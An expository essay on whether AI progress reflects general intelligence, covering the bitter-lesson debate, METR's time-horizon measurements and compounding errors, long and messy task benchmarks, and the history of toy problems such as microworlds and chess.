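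Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for changes over time. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, a single factor accounted for 92% of the variation on four tests. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun training models to reason at length, it accounted for 64%. In people, a single factor typically accounts for 40–60%. Krakauer suggests that models were becoming more specialised even as they improved overall, but he calls the results provisional, and four models are far too few to settle the question. Scores near the top of a test also leave little room for differences between models, which could weaken the common factor even without specialisation.

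### "The Bitter Lesson" and Brooks's reply

The success of general models seems to support an argument made before most of it happened. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers keep making the mistake of building their own knowledge of a problem into a system. This is satisfying and helps at first, but then progress levels off. Meanwhile computation gets cheaper, and a more general method that can use a lot of it overtakes theirs. Sutton thought this had happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Search and learning were the two methods that seemed to him able to use unlimited computation. He concluded that researchers should build systems that can make discoveries, and stop building in what people have already discovered.

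The following week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. Image classifiers worked because people had designed the network to recognise an object anywhere in the picture. People also chose each network's structure and gathered and labelled the examples, which Brooks considered just as much a way of building in knowledge. He wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including electricity. The computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain, and many of the networks were so expensive to train that only very large companies could afford it.

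Predicting the next word needs no human labels, so developers could train language models on vastly more data. In this respect, language models fit Sutton's account in a way that Brooks did not expect. The o3 result also fits Sutton's account, since the engineers' selection procedure for o1-ioi was obsolete within months.

But Brooks was right that the human work would turn up in other places. Developers now pay people to write example answers and build large collections of problems with automatic checks. Ficek and colleagues assembled 22,000 programming problems for their system, each with its own tests. The 2026 contest result also needed a new procedure to help the model search. Sutton would approve of the search, but people still had to design the procedure.

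It is also unclear whether language models are an example of the bitter lesson, because the text they learn from is a record of human knowledge. Sutton raised this in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He said that systems that learn from their own experience might overtake language models, and that this would be another instance of his lesson.

If Sutton is right, a specialised design will gain only a temporary lead, and researchers who want lasting progress should spend little time on it. If Brooks is right, each general advance will create new work for designers, and the total amount of design work won't fall much. Programming contests support both predictions, because a general model overtook the specialised design of 2024 and people had built another specialised one by 2026. Progress has continued so far despite the cost because companies have been willing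 to pay far more than Brooks thought sustainable.

### Whether narrow methods scaled up or a general one replaced them

Some people describe language models as narrow methods scaled up. Predicting the next word was once a small part of speech recognisers. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. On this view, other narrow methods should also become general with enough data and computation.

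More computation alone has often left a system narrow. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, was also a deep neural network trained on an enormous amount of play. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) points out that it could at first play only one of the game's three factions, and only on maps it knew, whereas even a weak human player easily adapts to a new map. Sublime took this as one sign that deep networks are a poor basis for AGI. It seems better evidence of how training data limits what a network learns, because training on a game doesn't reward knowledge of anything outside the game, while predicting web text rewards some knowledge of almost everything people write about.

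Others say that a new, general method replaced the narrow ones. This predicts that specialised systems will lose even at their own tasks, and that adding a new skill to a general model will usually take less work than building it from scratch. The translation results and o3's contest score support this. Developers got a system that could program, and that also turned out to translate, by training on a different objective rather than by enlarging Google's old translation system. The account goes too far if it implies that narrow research was wasted, since the transformer came from work on translation. It is also weaker if Epoch AI's contingent explanation is right, because developers would then have to work on each further skill separately, even though they could put them all in one model.

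Others think both accounts use too weak a standard of generality. Wang says that people who regard language models as the path to AGI usually take AGI to mean a system that can solve every problem humans can. NARS, a reasoning system he has long worked on, is instead meant to attempt any problem it can represent and learn to do better from its own experience, even if it starts out much less capable than a person. By that standard, a model could match people on a long list of tasks and still lack general intelligence, because it might be unable to master a new field its developers hadn't prepared it for.

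This view allows for high scores on familiar kinds of task, so they aren't evidence against it. Better evidence against it is that a language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, as GPT-3 did. But the model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so it doesn't build up skill from one conversation to the next unless someone stores notes for it or trains it again. The damage that imitation did in Huan and colleagues' experiment suggests that retraining isn't a simple remedy, because a model can lose old skills as it gains new ones.

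A better test would check whether a model's general score predicts how well it does a kind of work that is absent from its training data. Epoch AI has proposed something similar, but outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't be sure which tasks are new to the models.

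## Long and messy tasks

Language models can now attempt most jobs that people do at a computer, but many take hours or days. Someone who files a travel claim has to read the company's rules, match receipts to card payments, notice an email that changes an amount, ask about a missing invoice, and check the form before sending it. An agent, a model that takes a series of actions with tools, may do each part well most of the time and still rarely file a correct claim.

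### How errors compound

Small errors add up over a long task, as they did for the cube-stacking robot. If an agent gets each of *n* independent steps right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result, its chance of success is

$$P=p^n$$

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. In 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, applied this reasoning to language models, which write one token at a time. He concluded that longer answers are more likely to go wrong, and that no small change to the models would fix this.

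The formula assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If it catches and repairs a share *c* of its mistakes in time, the chance of success becomes

$$P=\big(1-(1-p)(1-c)\big)^n$$

If the same agent corrects nine in ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error. It then finishes the 100-step task about 90% of the time, and its success rate falls to 37% only when the task has 1,000 steps.

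Language models must already recover from many of their own mistakes. NVIDIA's programming model can write up to 255,000 tokens in one attempt at a contest problem. If any wrong token ruined the attempt, the model would have to get fewer than three tokens in a million wrong to succeed on half of its attempts at that length. More plausibly, it writes many wrong tokens and later corrects or ignores them. LeCun's argument for a general limit on long outputs is therefore weak, but it still applies to mistakes that an agent doesn't notice.

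Agents have become better at noticing when an action isn't working. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, describes a sample of failed attempts by two models. GPT-4 failed in 12 of its 31 failed attempts because it kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's later model o1 did this in only 2 of 32, though it gave up too early in 16.

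In real tasks, errors at different steps are not independent, and this can help or hurt. An agent that misunderstands one task in a hundred, gets every step of that task wrong, and makes no other mistakes is right on 99% of steps and also finishes 99% of its tasks, however long they are. But one mistake can also cause more. Akshit Sinha and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models keeping a running total made more errors when the preceding text contained their own earlier errors. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it.

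### METR's time horizon

There is no standard way to count the steps in a real task, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Its original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They ranged from picking out a certain kind of file by its name (three seconds), through fixing the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes), to making a program for testing trading strategies run much faster (eight hours). Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and METR took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 21 tasks, it used researchers' estimates instead.

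Each model then attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the results, which is equivalent to

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human time for a task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted success rate is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%, which is *h* × 4^(−1/β). If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

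A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

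The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. More recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks, and the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error (METR, 2026). In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the suite has too few tasks of that length.

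Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, human time is a poor predictor of how hard a task is for a model. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold gain. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they point out that nobody knows how difficulty will rise with human time on tasks longer than those METR has tested.

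### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple explanation for METR's curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

$$P(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord noted that this would happen if a long task were a chain of subtasks that all had to succeed, and that it would suggest agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

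Under the constant-rate model, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. In METR's data, the two were 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which is reasonably close given the noise. But on the same suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, compared with the 93 minutes the model predicts.

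Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton had fitted curves with an extra parameter, *k*, that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. The rate is constant when *k* is 1 and falls when *k* is lower. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* puts *k* at about 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for people, so people's success drops off more slowly on very long tasks. Even this doesn't fully explain Opus 4.5, since a *k* of 0.6 would give it an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. Ord found the case puzzling and thought it might be noise.

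The failure rate may only appear to fall. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate within each task, but half the tasks are easy for it, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 20 minutes. It will succeed at 53% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, 53% success at one hour would imply only 28% at two hours. The actual figure is higher because most of the successes come from easy tasks, the agent having failed nearly all the hard ones by then. This makes the agent seem to become more reliable as it works. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of success against task length can't rule it out.

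Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. If failures were mostly bad luck, a second attempt would often turn out differently from the first. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent and only how long the task takes people mattered. Much of the variation therefore comes from which tasks a model can do. Zhao used this agreement between attempts to estimate how the failure rate changes during a task, and found no clear evidence that it falls for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the rate seemed to rise, as it would if errors led to more errors. But in the newer data that result disappeared for tasks that METR had timed with people, and it depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. Researchers would have to test the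 same task at several lengths to settle the question.

Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but according to Ord, their estimates of the longest task an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20. A company therefore can't tell from an agent's 50% horizon which tasks it could safely leave the agent to do alone.

### What makes a task messy

METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. The instructions are complete, an automatic test checks whether the agent has succeeded, and nobody else is involved. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works and whether its resources are limited. For tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. That counts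 against the idea that current methods can't handle messy tasks at all, although even the messiest of these tasks had an automatic test.

How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the project. METR hired contractors to fix problems in its own software, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who normally maintained it. The agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times. If that ratio held generally, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to about one to three hours of work for someone who knew the project. An agent usually starts each job as a newcomer because it keeps little of what it learned on the last one, which some researchers attribute to a lack of continual learning.

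METR has also studied how much the automatic tests miss. In August 2025 it reported that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks from established open-source projects, but none of its work was good enough to add to the projects as it stood. Common faults were missing documentation, too few tests and untidy code. In a larger METR comparison, published in March 2026, four maintainers reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code for a widely used coding benchmark. They would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for maintainers also rejecting some code written by people. Unlike human programmers, the agents had no chance to respond to comments, so some of the rejected code may have been easy to fix.

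### Experienced developers with AI tools

A person who works alongside the agent can correct it and supply what it doesn't know, but this doesn't always save time. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took them 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

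The developers were using early-2025 tools and knew their projects so well that they had less to gain from AI than most people would. METR began a second trial in August 2025. In February 2026 it estimated that developers from the original group were taking 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, although the margins of error for both groups included no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers had refused to take part or had held back certain tasks to avoid having to do them without AI.

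The original result therefore no longer describes current tools. But it still shows that people can be badly wrong about whether AI is saving them time, so surveys of satisfied users are weak evidence that it does.

### Office work and freelance projects

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tests agents on 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. One task is a travel claim like the one described above, with a new email arriving partway through. The benchmark uses an average of 27 checks per task to measure how much of it the agent has done correctly.

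In the paper's own tests, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing about 55% of the checks on average but completing only 20.6% of the tasks. On the original OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person two minutes, leading models completed 79% to 83% of tasks. Within the new benchmark, success also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take longer than 163 minutes.

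The agents could click, type and write code well, but they failed because they forgot a condition they had been given, missed information that arrived late, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes. Their failures only roughly fit the arithmetic of compounding errors, since an agent that passed each of 27 checks independently with a probability of 55% would have completed fewer than one task in ten million.

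Scores have since risen. Steel.dev, which collects published results, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of tasks and had a partial-credit score of 77.9%. Anthropic reported these figures itself, after modifying the tasks and grading, so they aren't directly comparable with the paper's.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance jobs, including architecture, video animation, audio, product design and data analysis. Its 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. People judge whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. Eight months later, the best score was 16.1%,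 by Claude Fable 5, followed by Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to The Decoder.

Results on OpenAI's GDPval are far more favourable. Professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A typical task takes several hours. Other professionals in the same occupation compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, the best model won or tied in just under 48% of comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83% for GPT-5.4.

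### Open-ended research

Research is even messier, because part of the job is deciding what counts as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges had already spent months forming their own views of the questions. Still, the combination of competent engineering and poor research fits what METR found later in the year.

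METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

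One likely reason is that developers train models heavily on problems whose answers a program can check. Nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

### Why the results disagree

GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83% of GDPval comparisons, while its successor, GPT-5.5, produced acceptable work for 6% of freelance projects and completed 13% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. These numbers can all be right because the tests differ in their tasks, the information the agent gets and how the results are graded.

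Most GDPval tasks call for documents, spreadsheets or slides, which language models handle well. Many of the freelance projects call for video, sound or three-dimensional models, where an agent can't easily see or hear what is wrong with its own work. The freelance projects are also several times longer than the GDPval tasks.

GDPval puts nearly everything the model needs into the request and the attached files, whereas in OSWorld 2.0 the agent has to find an employee number in an old report, or realise that two records conflict. Even the freelance projects leave out much ordinary work, such as the conversations in which a client works out what to ask for. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to correlate with practical usefulness. But they argue that the tasks in both are so self-contained that even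 high scores would not show that AI could take over a whole profession.

The same work can get a different result depending on how it is judged. Opus 4.8 scores 55% or 21% on the same OSWorld attempts, depending on whether it gets credit for unfinished tasks. Code that passes a test may not satisfy a maintainer. A GDPval judge only compares the model's work with a person's, and may prefer the model's even if it has a fault that would matter to a client. Partial credit and side-by-side comparisons are a fair guide for someone who will check and finish the work, but the stricter scores are more relevant to someone who wants to let an agent work unsupervised.

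Companies' own records avoid some of these problems because they cover work that people actually wanted done. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks in real use than METR's chart suggests. He says the length of real task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on that chart implied. This seriously challenges those forecasts, but people tend to give an agent harder jobs as it improves, which would hold down its success rate even as its abilities grew.

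### Long tasks that agents have finished

Some agents have completed projects that would take a person months. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code in the C language into instructions a processor can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code over about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of almost $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system's kernel for three types of processor. A project that long could not have succeeded if every small error had been fatal.

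The agents wrote the compiler without Carlini directing each step, but he built the system that ran them, chose and improved the tests, and changed the set-up when they got stuck. At one point all 16 agents were working on the same fault and overwriting one another's repairs, so he used an existing compiler as a reference to divide up the work. He could do this because good C compilers already exist and decades of tests come with them. The finished compiler still relied on an existing one for a small part of the job and produced slow code. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. The project is strong evidence that agents can keep going for a very long time when they can use a program to find their errors, but it is weaker evidence about work without such a check.

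METR found evidence of a broader effect when it examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If that is right, AI is already making a large difference to a complicated, long-running real-world activity. But progress was measured on tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

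Anthropic's staff told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants, and that research progress didn't yet come mainly from work the models did alone. In informal polls, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave those estimates very little weight, partly because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to a whole company. Another reason for caution is that developers in METR's own trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

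## Small problems used to study how intelligence works

A program that works only on a toy problem can still teach researchers something about intelligence. Minsky and Papert argued this about their coloured blocks in 1971, and other researchers argued it more fully in their replies to Lighthill two years later. The strength of the argument depends on whether a toy problem gives researchers a way of describing problems, a method for solving them, or only publicity.

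### Toy problems as experiments

Lighthill had divided AI into practical automation, computer studies of the brain, and a doubtful category in between. McCarthy replied that this left out the field's main scientific activity, studying the structure of information and problem solving for its own sake. He thought the way to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Researchers can therefore find out what a class of problems requires by writing programs for it, and they should choose problems that test ways of representing information and mechanisms for using it.

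McCarthy mentioned that a Soviet computer scientist had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists have used since about 1910 to study heredity. Flies are cheap and breed in under two weeks, but geneticists learned so much from them because flies inherit genes in much the same way as other animals. Chess is also easy to study because it has exact rules and a clear result, but the analogy doesn't establish whether chess shares its mechanisms with other problems.

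Chess did at least let researchers test their ideas by building programs. McCarthy predicted that master-level play would need more than better tree search. He thought a program would also have to recognise patterns that correspond to "chess ideas" and divide a position into parts it could analyse separately. In 1983 Belle, a chess machine from Bell Laboratories, proved him wrong by reaching master level mainly through faster search, at up to about 160,000 positions a second.

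In his reply to Lighthill, Sutherland argued that researchers shouldn't simply take their problems from industry. Someone with a practical job ought to find the cheapest solution, which may teach nothing about intelligence. Practical problems also require specialist knowledge, so they are poor material for teaching and developing techniques. A basic researcher can choose any problem that makes a good test bed and ignore useful shortcuts. Sutherland accepted that a single heuristic has limited use but thought the methods for combining heuristics were not specific to one task.

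Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who commented in the same volume, pointed out that several of the programming ideas Sutherland credited to this research had come from elsewhere, and he doubted that there were many general principles to find. He suggested that any middle ground between studying people and automating useful jobs was making machines do "complicated and useless things".

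Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, gave a better idea of what a general principle might look like. A program for chess endgames contains a theory of endgames, not of intelligence, but researchers can compare several such programs and write down what they have in common as an algorithm. Michie thought that being able to test a theory by running it on a machine gave these researchers an advantage over the philosophers who had asked similar questions.

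One of his examples was a toy problem that his Edinburgh colleague Robin Popplestone had devised. A robot hand that can't see or feel lives in a world with two places, "here" and "there". It can go to either place, let go of whatever it holds, or pick up an object at random from where it is. There is at least one object "here", and everything "here" is red. The hand has to get a red object to the other place. It should let go, go "here", pick something up, and go "there". (It lets go first because it might already be holding something that isn't red.)

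A person can solve this in a few seconds. But a programmer who states it in formal logic runs into the frame problem, and Michie reported that the extra statements needed to handle it made automatic deduction intractable even in such a tiny world. Simulating the world instead, with a procedure for each action, avoids those statements, but simple simulations become awkward when objects have complicated relations to one another. Michie used the case to illustrate McCarthy and Hayes's distinction between the facts a program needs to imply the solution and the practical method it needs to derive the solution from them.

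The small world makes this a good experiment. With only two places and three actions, missing knowledge of the world can't explain a program's failure, whereas the makers of a robot that fails to tidy a stranger's house can't easily tell why it failed.

McCarthy's "mutilated checkerboard", which Michie also discussed, tests how much a good representation helps. The problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left after two opposite corner squares are removed from an 8 × 8 board. A program that tries one arrangement after another faces a combinatorial explosion, which gets much worse on a bigger board. But opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the answer is no, and the same argument works on an 80 × 80 board. The difficulty for AI is getting a program to find by itself that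 colour matters.

Michie thought a more impressive achievement might not teach researchers more. The computer that guided Apollo to the Moon was a masterpiece, but a few equations described its whole environment. He thought a walk to the tobacconist would be much harder for a machine, because the stairs might be blocked, the door locked or the weather foul. He listed seven abilities that a complete intelligent system should have, such as making plans and recovering from errors, and gave the Apollo software a significant mark for only one of them.

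### Whether microworlds add up to a world

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, objected mainly that microworlds leave out much of what is involved in an activity like walking to the tobacconist. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, they wrote that researchers around 1970 hoped to make their microworlds gradually more realistic and then combine them until they approached the real world. They thought these researchers were confusing a set of related facts with a world, meaning the objects, purposes, skills and practices that give human activities their sense. The business world and the theatre world, for example, are parts of everyday life and make sense only to someone who already understands it. A table of blocks has no such background, so a program with ten microworlds is no closer to having that background.

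In lecture notes, Dreyfus (1998) discussed the rule that people don't want a birthday present that duplicates something they already have. The rule is false for dollar bills, marbles and cookies, and those exceptions have their own exceptions, such as a person with too many marbles. The designer of a microworld can leave out everything that would require this kind of knowledge.

In 1968, Papert answered an earlier attack by Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He complained that Dreyfus couldn't imagine how a particular algorithm would work and took this as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. That was a fair warning, but researchers never combined microworlds into general common sense. Language models instead acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge from examples of how people write. This fits the Dreyfus brothers' suggestion that common sense may consist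 of knowing what to do in a vast number of cases, without a theory. It fits less well with their suspicion that a network would need a humanlike body, needs and emotions to generalise as people do.

Even if the brothers were right about microworlds as building blocks, their argument doesn't apply to microworlds used as experiments. Popplestone's blind hand showed a difficulty with logical descriptions of actions that remains in larger worlds, although the hand was never going to become part of a household robot.

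### First steps and continuums

Researchers have often claimed more than this for a small program. In 1964 Thomas Evans wrote one that solved geometric analogies from intelligence tests, in which A is to B as C is to one of several figures. It described A and B, worked out what changed from one to the other, applied the same change to the description of C, and looked for the figure that matched. It did about as well as fifteen-year-olds. Minsky and Papert admitted that it could handle only one kind of problem and didn't improve with experience. But they called the program's theory of analogy, or some equivalent, "a necessary and important step", because they considered analogy vital to thinking.

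Hubert Dreyfus considered claims like this a mistake, which he called the "first-step fallacy", a term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's description of it. The fallacy is to assume that AI has been moving along a continuum towards intelligence since the first programs, so that any improvement counts as progress. Stuart Dreyfus compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. Mitchell argues that narrow and general intelligence do not lie on one continuum, and notes that people had hailed Deep Blue, Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards something more general.

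The monkey is nearer the Moon, but height is a poor measure of its progress because getting there depends on abilities that climbing doesn't develop. In the same way, the first-step argument shows that success on a narrow task isn't enough evidence of progress towards general intelligence, though a particular success may still be a step. Of Mitchell's three examples, the case for GPT-3 as a step is now much the strongest, because developers got far more capable general models by enlarging and further training the same kind of network. The publicity for GPT-3 and Deep Blue sounded much the same, but researchers had some reason to tell them apart by their abilities, since GPT-3 could already attempt many kinds of task in 2020 and Deep Blue could only play chess.

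Under some definitions, a narrow skill can count as intelligence. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a talk by David Krakauer, who defines intelligence as acquiring representations and rules that help to solve problems, even in one small domain. His example was the Rubik's cube. People who can see the cube need to attend to only part of its state at a time, but they must learn a more complicated set of rules. Blindfolded solvers must memorise the whole state, and they make more errors. The example shows how a representation can change the difficulty of a problem, which is useful to know even if solving the cube doesn't count as intelligence.

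### Names and missing difficulties

The words used to describe a program can make a small result look general. Mitchell quotes a 1976 complaint by the AI researcher Drew McDermott about colleagues who gave a program's main loop a name like UNDERSTAND, as if the name showed that the program understood anything. He advised them to call the loop G0034 and see whether they could still persuade anyone that it carried out part of understanding. Mitchell finds the same habit in later claims that Watson could "read" medical texts.

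According to Ireson-Paine's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a short account with the same title as McDermott's paper, McDermott also mocked researchers who write as though finding the faults in version I of a program were as good as having version II. This is a problem for anyone who defends toy problems by saying that failures are instructive, since somebody still has to act on the lesson. McDermott still wanted researchers to work on such problems, but to do it better. McDermott (1976) ends the paper by calling most AI workers responsible people and guessing that other fields have equally bad faults.

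Rodney Brooks argued in papers from 1990 and 1991 that simplified worlds remove the hard part of intelligence. A researcher might tell a program that a person can sit or stand on a chair, and ask it to plan how the person can reach some bananas. A real person in the room first has to pick out the chair and realise that its height matters here but its colour doesn't. Brooks thought that researchers did this work themselves and left the program with little to do except search. He instead built robots that reacted directly to their sensors in ordinary rooms.

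Sutherland had used part of the same argument to defend AI. He said researchers needed robots because people process so much information unconsciously that they overlook the problems involved. Nobody had appreciated how messy real images were until someone tried to make a machine interpret them. Brooks's argument therefore limits what researchers can learn from a toy problem. They can't learn how to recognise a chair by working on a world of ready-labelled chairs, but they may still learn something about planning.

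Brooks's robots also left out parts of intelligence, including language and long-term planning. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh objected in 1991 that much of what people do requires concepts that such machines lacked. The company Brooks co-founded later sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners, which can clean real, untidy floors but do only one job.

### McCarthy's complaints about chess

McCarthy defended toy problems but disliked the way many of his colleagues used them. In his reply to Lighthill, he complained of the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something for the first time and writes a paper announcing it, without identifying the mechanism or even explaining clearly how the program works. His example was a newsletter that printed the scores of a computer chess tournament as though the programs were human players whose insides nobody could examine.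 He wanted to know why a program had missed the right move, what class of positions had caused the trouble, and how a later program could recognise that class.

By 1997, John McCarthy thought competition had largely taken over computer chess. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov that year, he wrote in *Science* that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had bred fruit flies for racing since 1910, producing some very fast flies and only a little science.

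Competition doesn't always have this effect. Contests between SAT solvers helped improve general methods, as Geffner noted of solvers more broadly. But those contests keep adding new problems from different fields, so a trick that works on only one of them doesn't help an entrant much. A chess tournament always uses the same game, and a team can win with faster chess hardware.

### What researchers took from particular toy problems

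One way to judge a toy problem is by what other work reused from it. Researchers may reuse a representation (a way of describing problems) or an algorithm (a procedure for solving them). Sometimes people cite a success as a reason to expect success elsewhere but use little of what produced it.

#### Pushing boxes between rooms

STRIPS, a planning program from the Stanford Research Institute, is a good example of a lasting representation. In one problem Michie describes, a robot had to push objects so that a box ended up in a certain room, without ever leaving a wedge and a box in the same room. STRIPS described each action by listing what must be true beforehand, what the action makes true and what it makes false, and it assumed that everything else stayed the same.

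Planners still use descendants of this notation to describe parcels, trucks and other things. The notation also made later algorithms possible. For example, a modern planner can estimate its distance from a goal by assuming that facts, once true, stay true, which it does by ignoring the list of what each action makes false. Researchers kept the notation but largely replaced the procedure that STRIPS itself used to find plans.

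#### Labelling drawings of blocks

Work on drawings of blocks had nearly the opposite result. David Huffman gave every line in such a drawing one of four labels. The line could be a convex edge, a concave edge, or an edge with only one of its two surfaces visible, which needs two labels because that surface may lie on either side. A drawing of a cube has nine lines, and so

$$4^9 = 262{,}144$$

possible labellings. But with simple solid objects, only a few combinations of labels can occur where lines meet. For the cube, only four labellings obey the rules at every corner. They correspond to a cube that floats, stands on a surface, or is attached to a surface on one of two sides.

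David Waltz extended the scheme in the early 1970s to cover shadows and cracks, using about 50 labels for each line. This greatly increased the number of combinations, but the problem didn't become harder, because the richer description ruled out a larger share of them. According to figures that Michie reproduces, a corner where three lines meet had about 125,000 combinations of labels, of which no more than about 500, or 0.4%, were physically possible. In Huffman's scheme, 3 of the 64 combinations for an arrow-shaped corner are possible, or about 5%.

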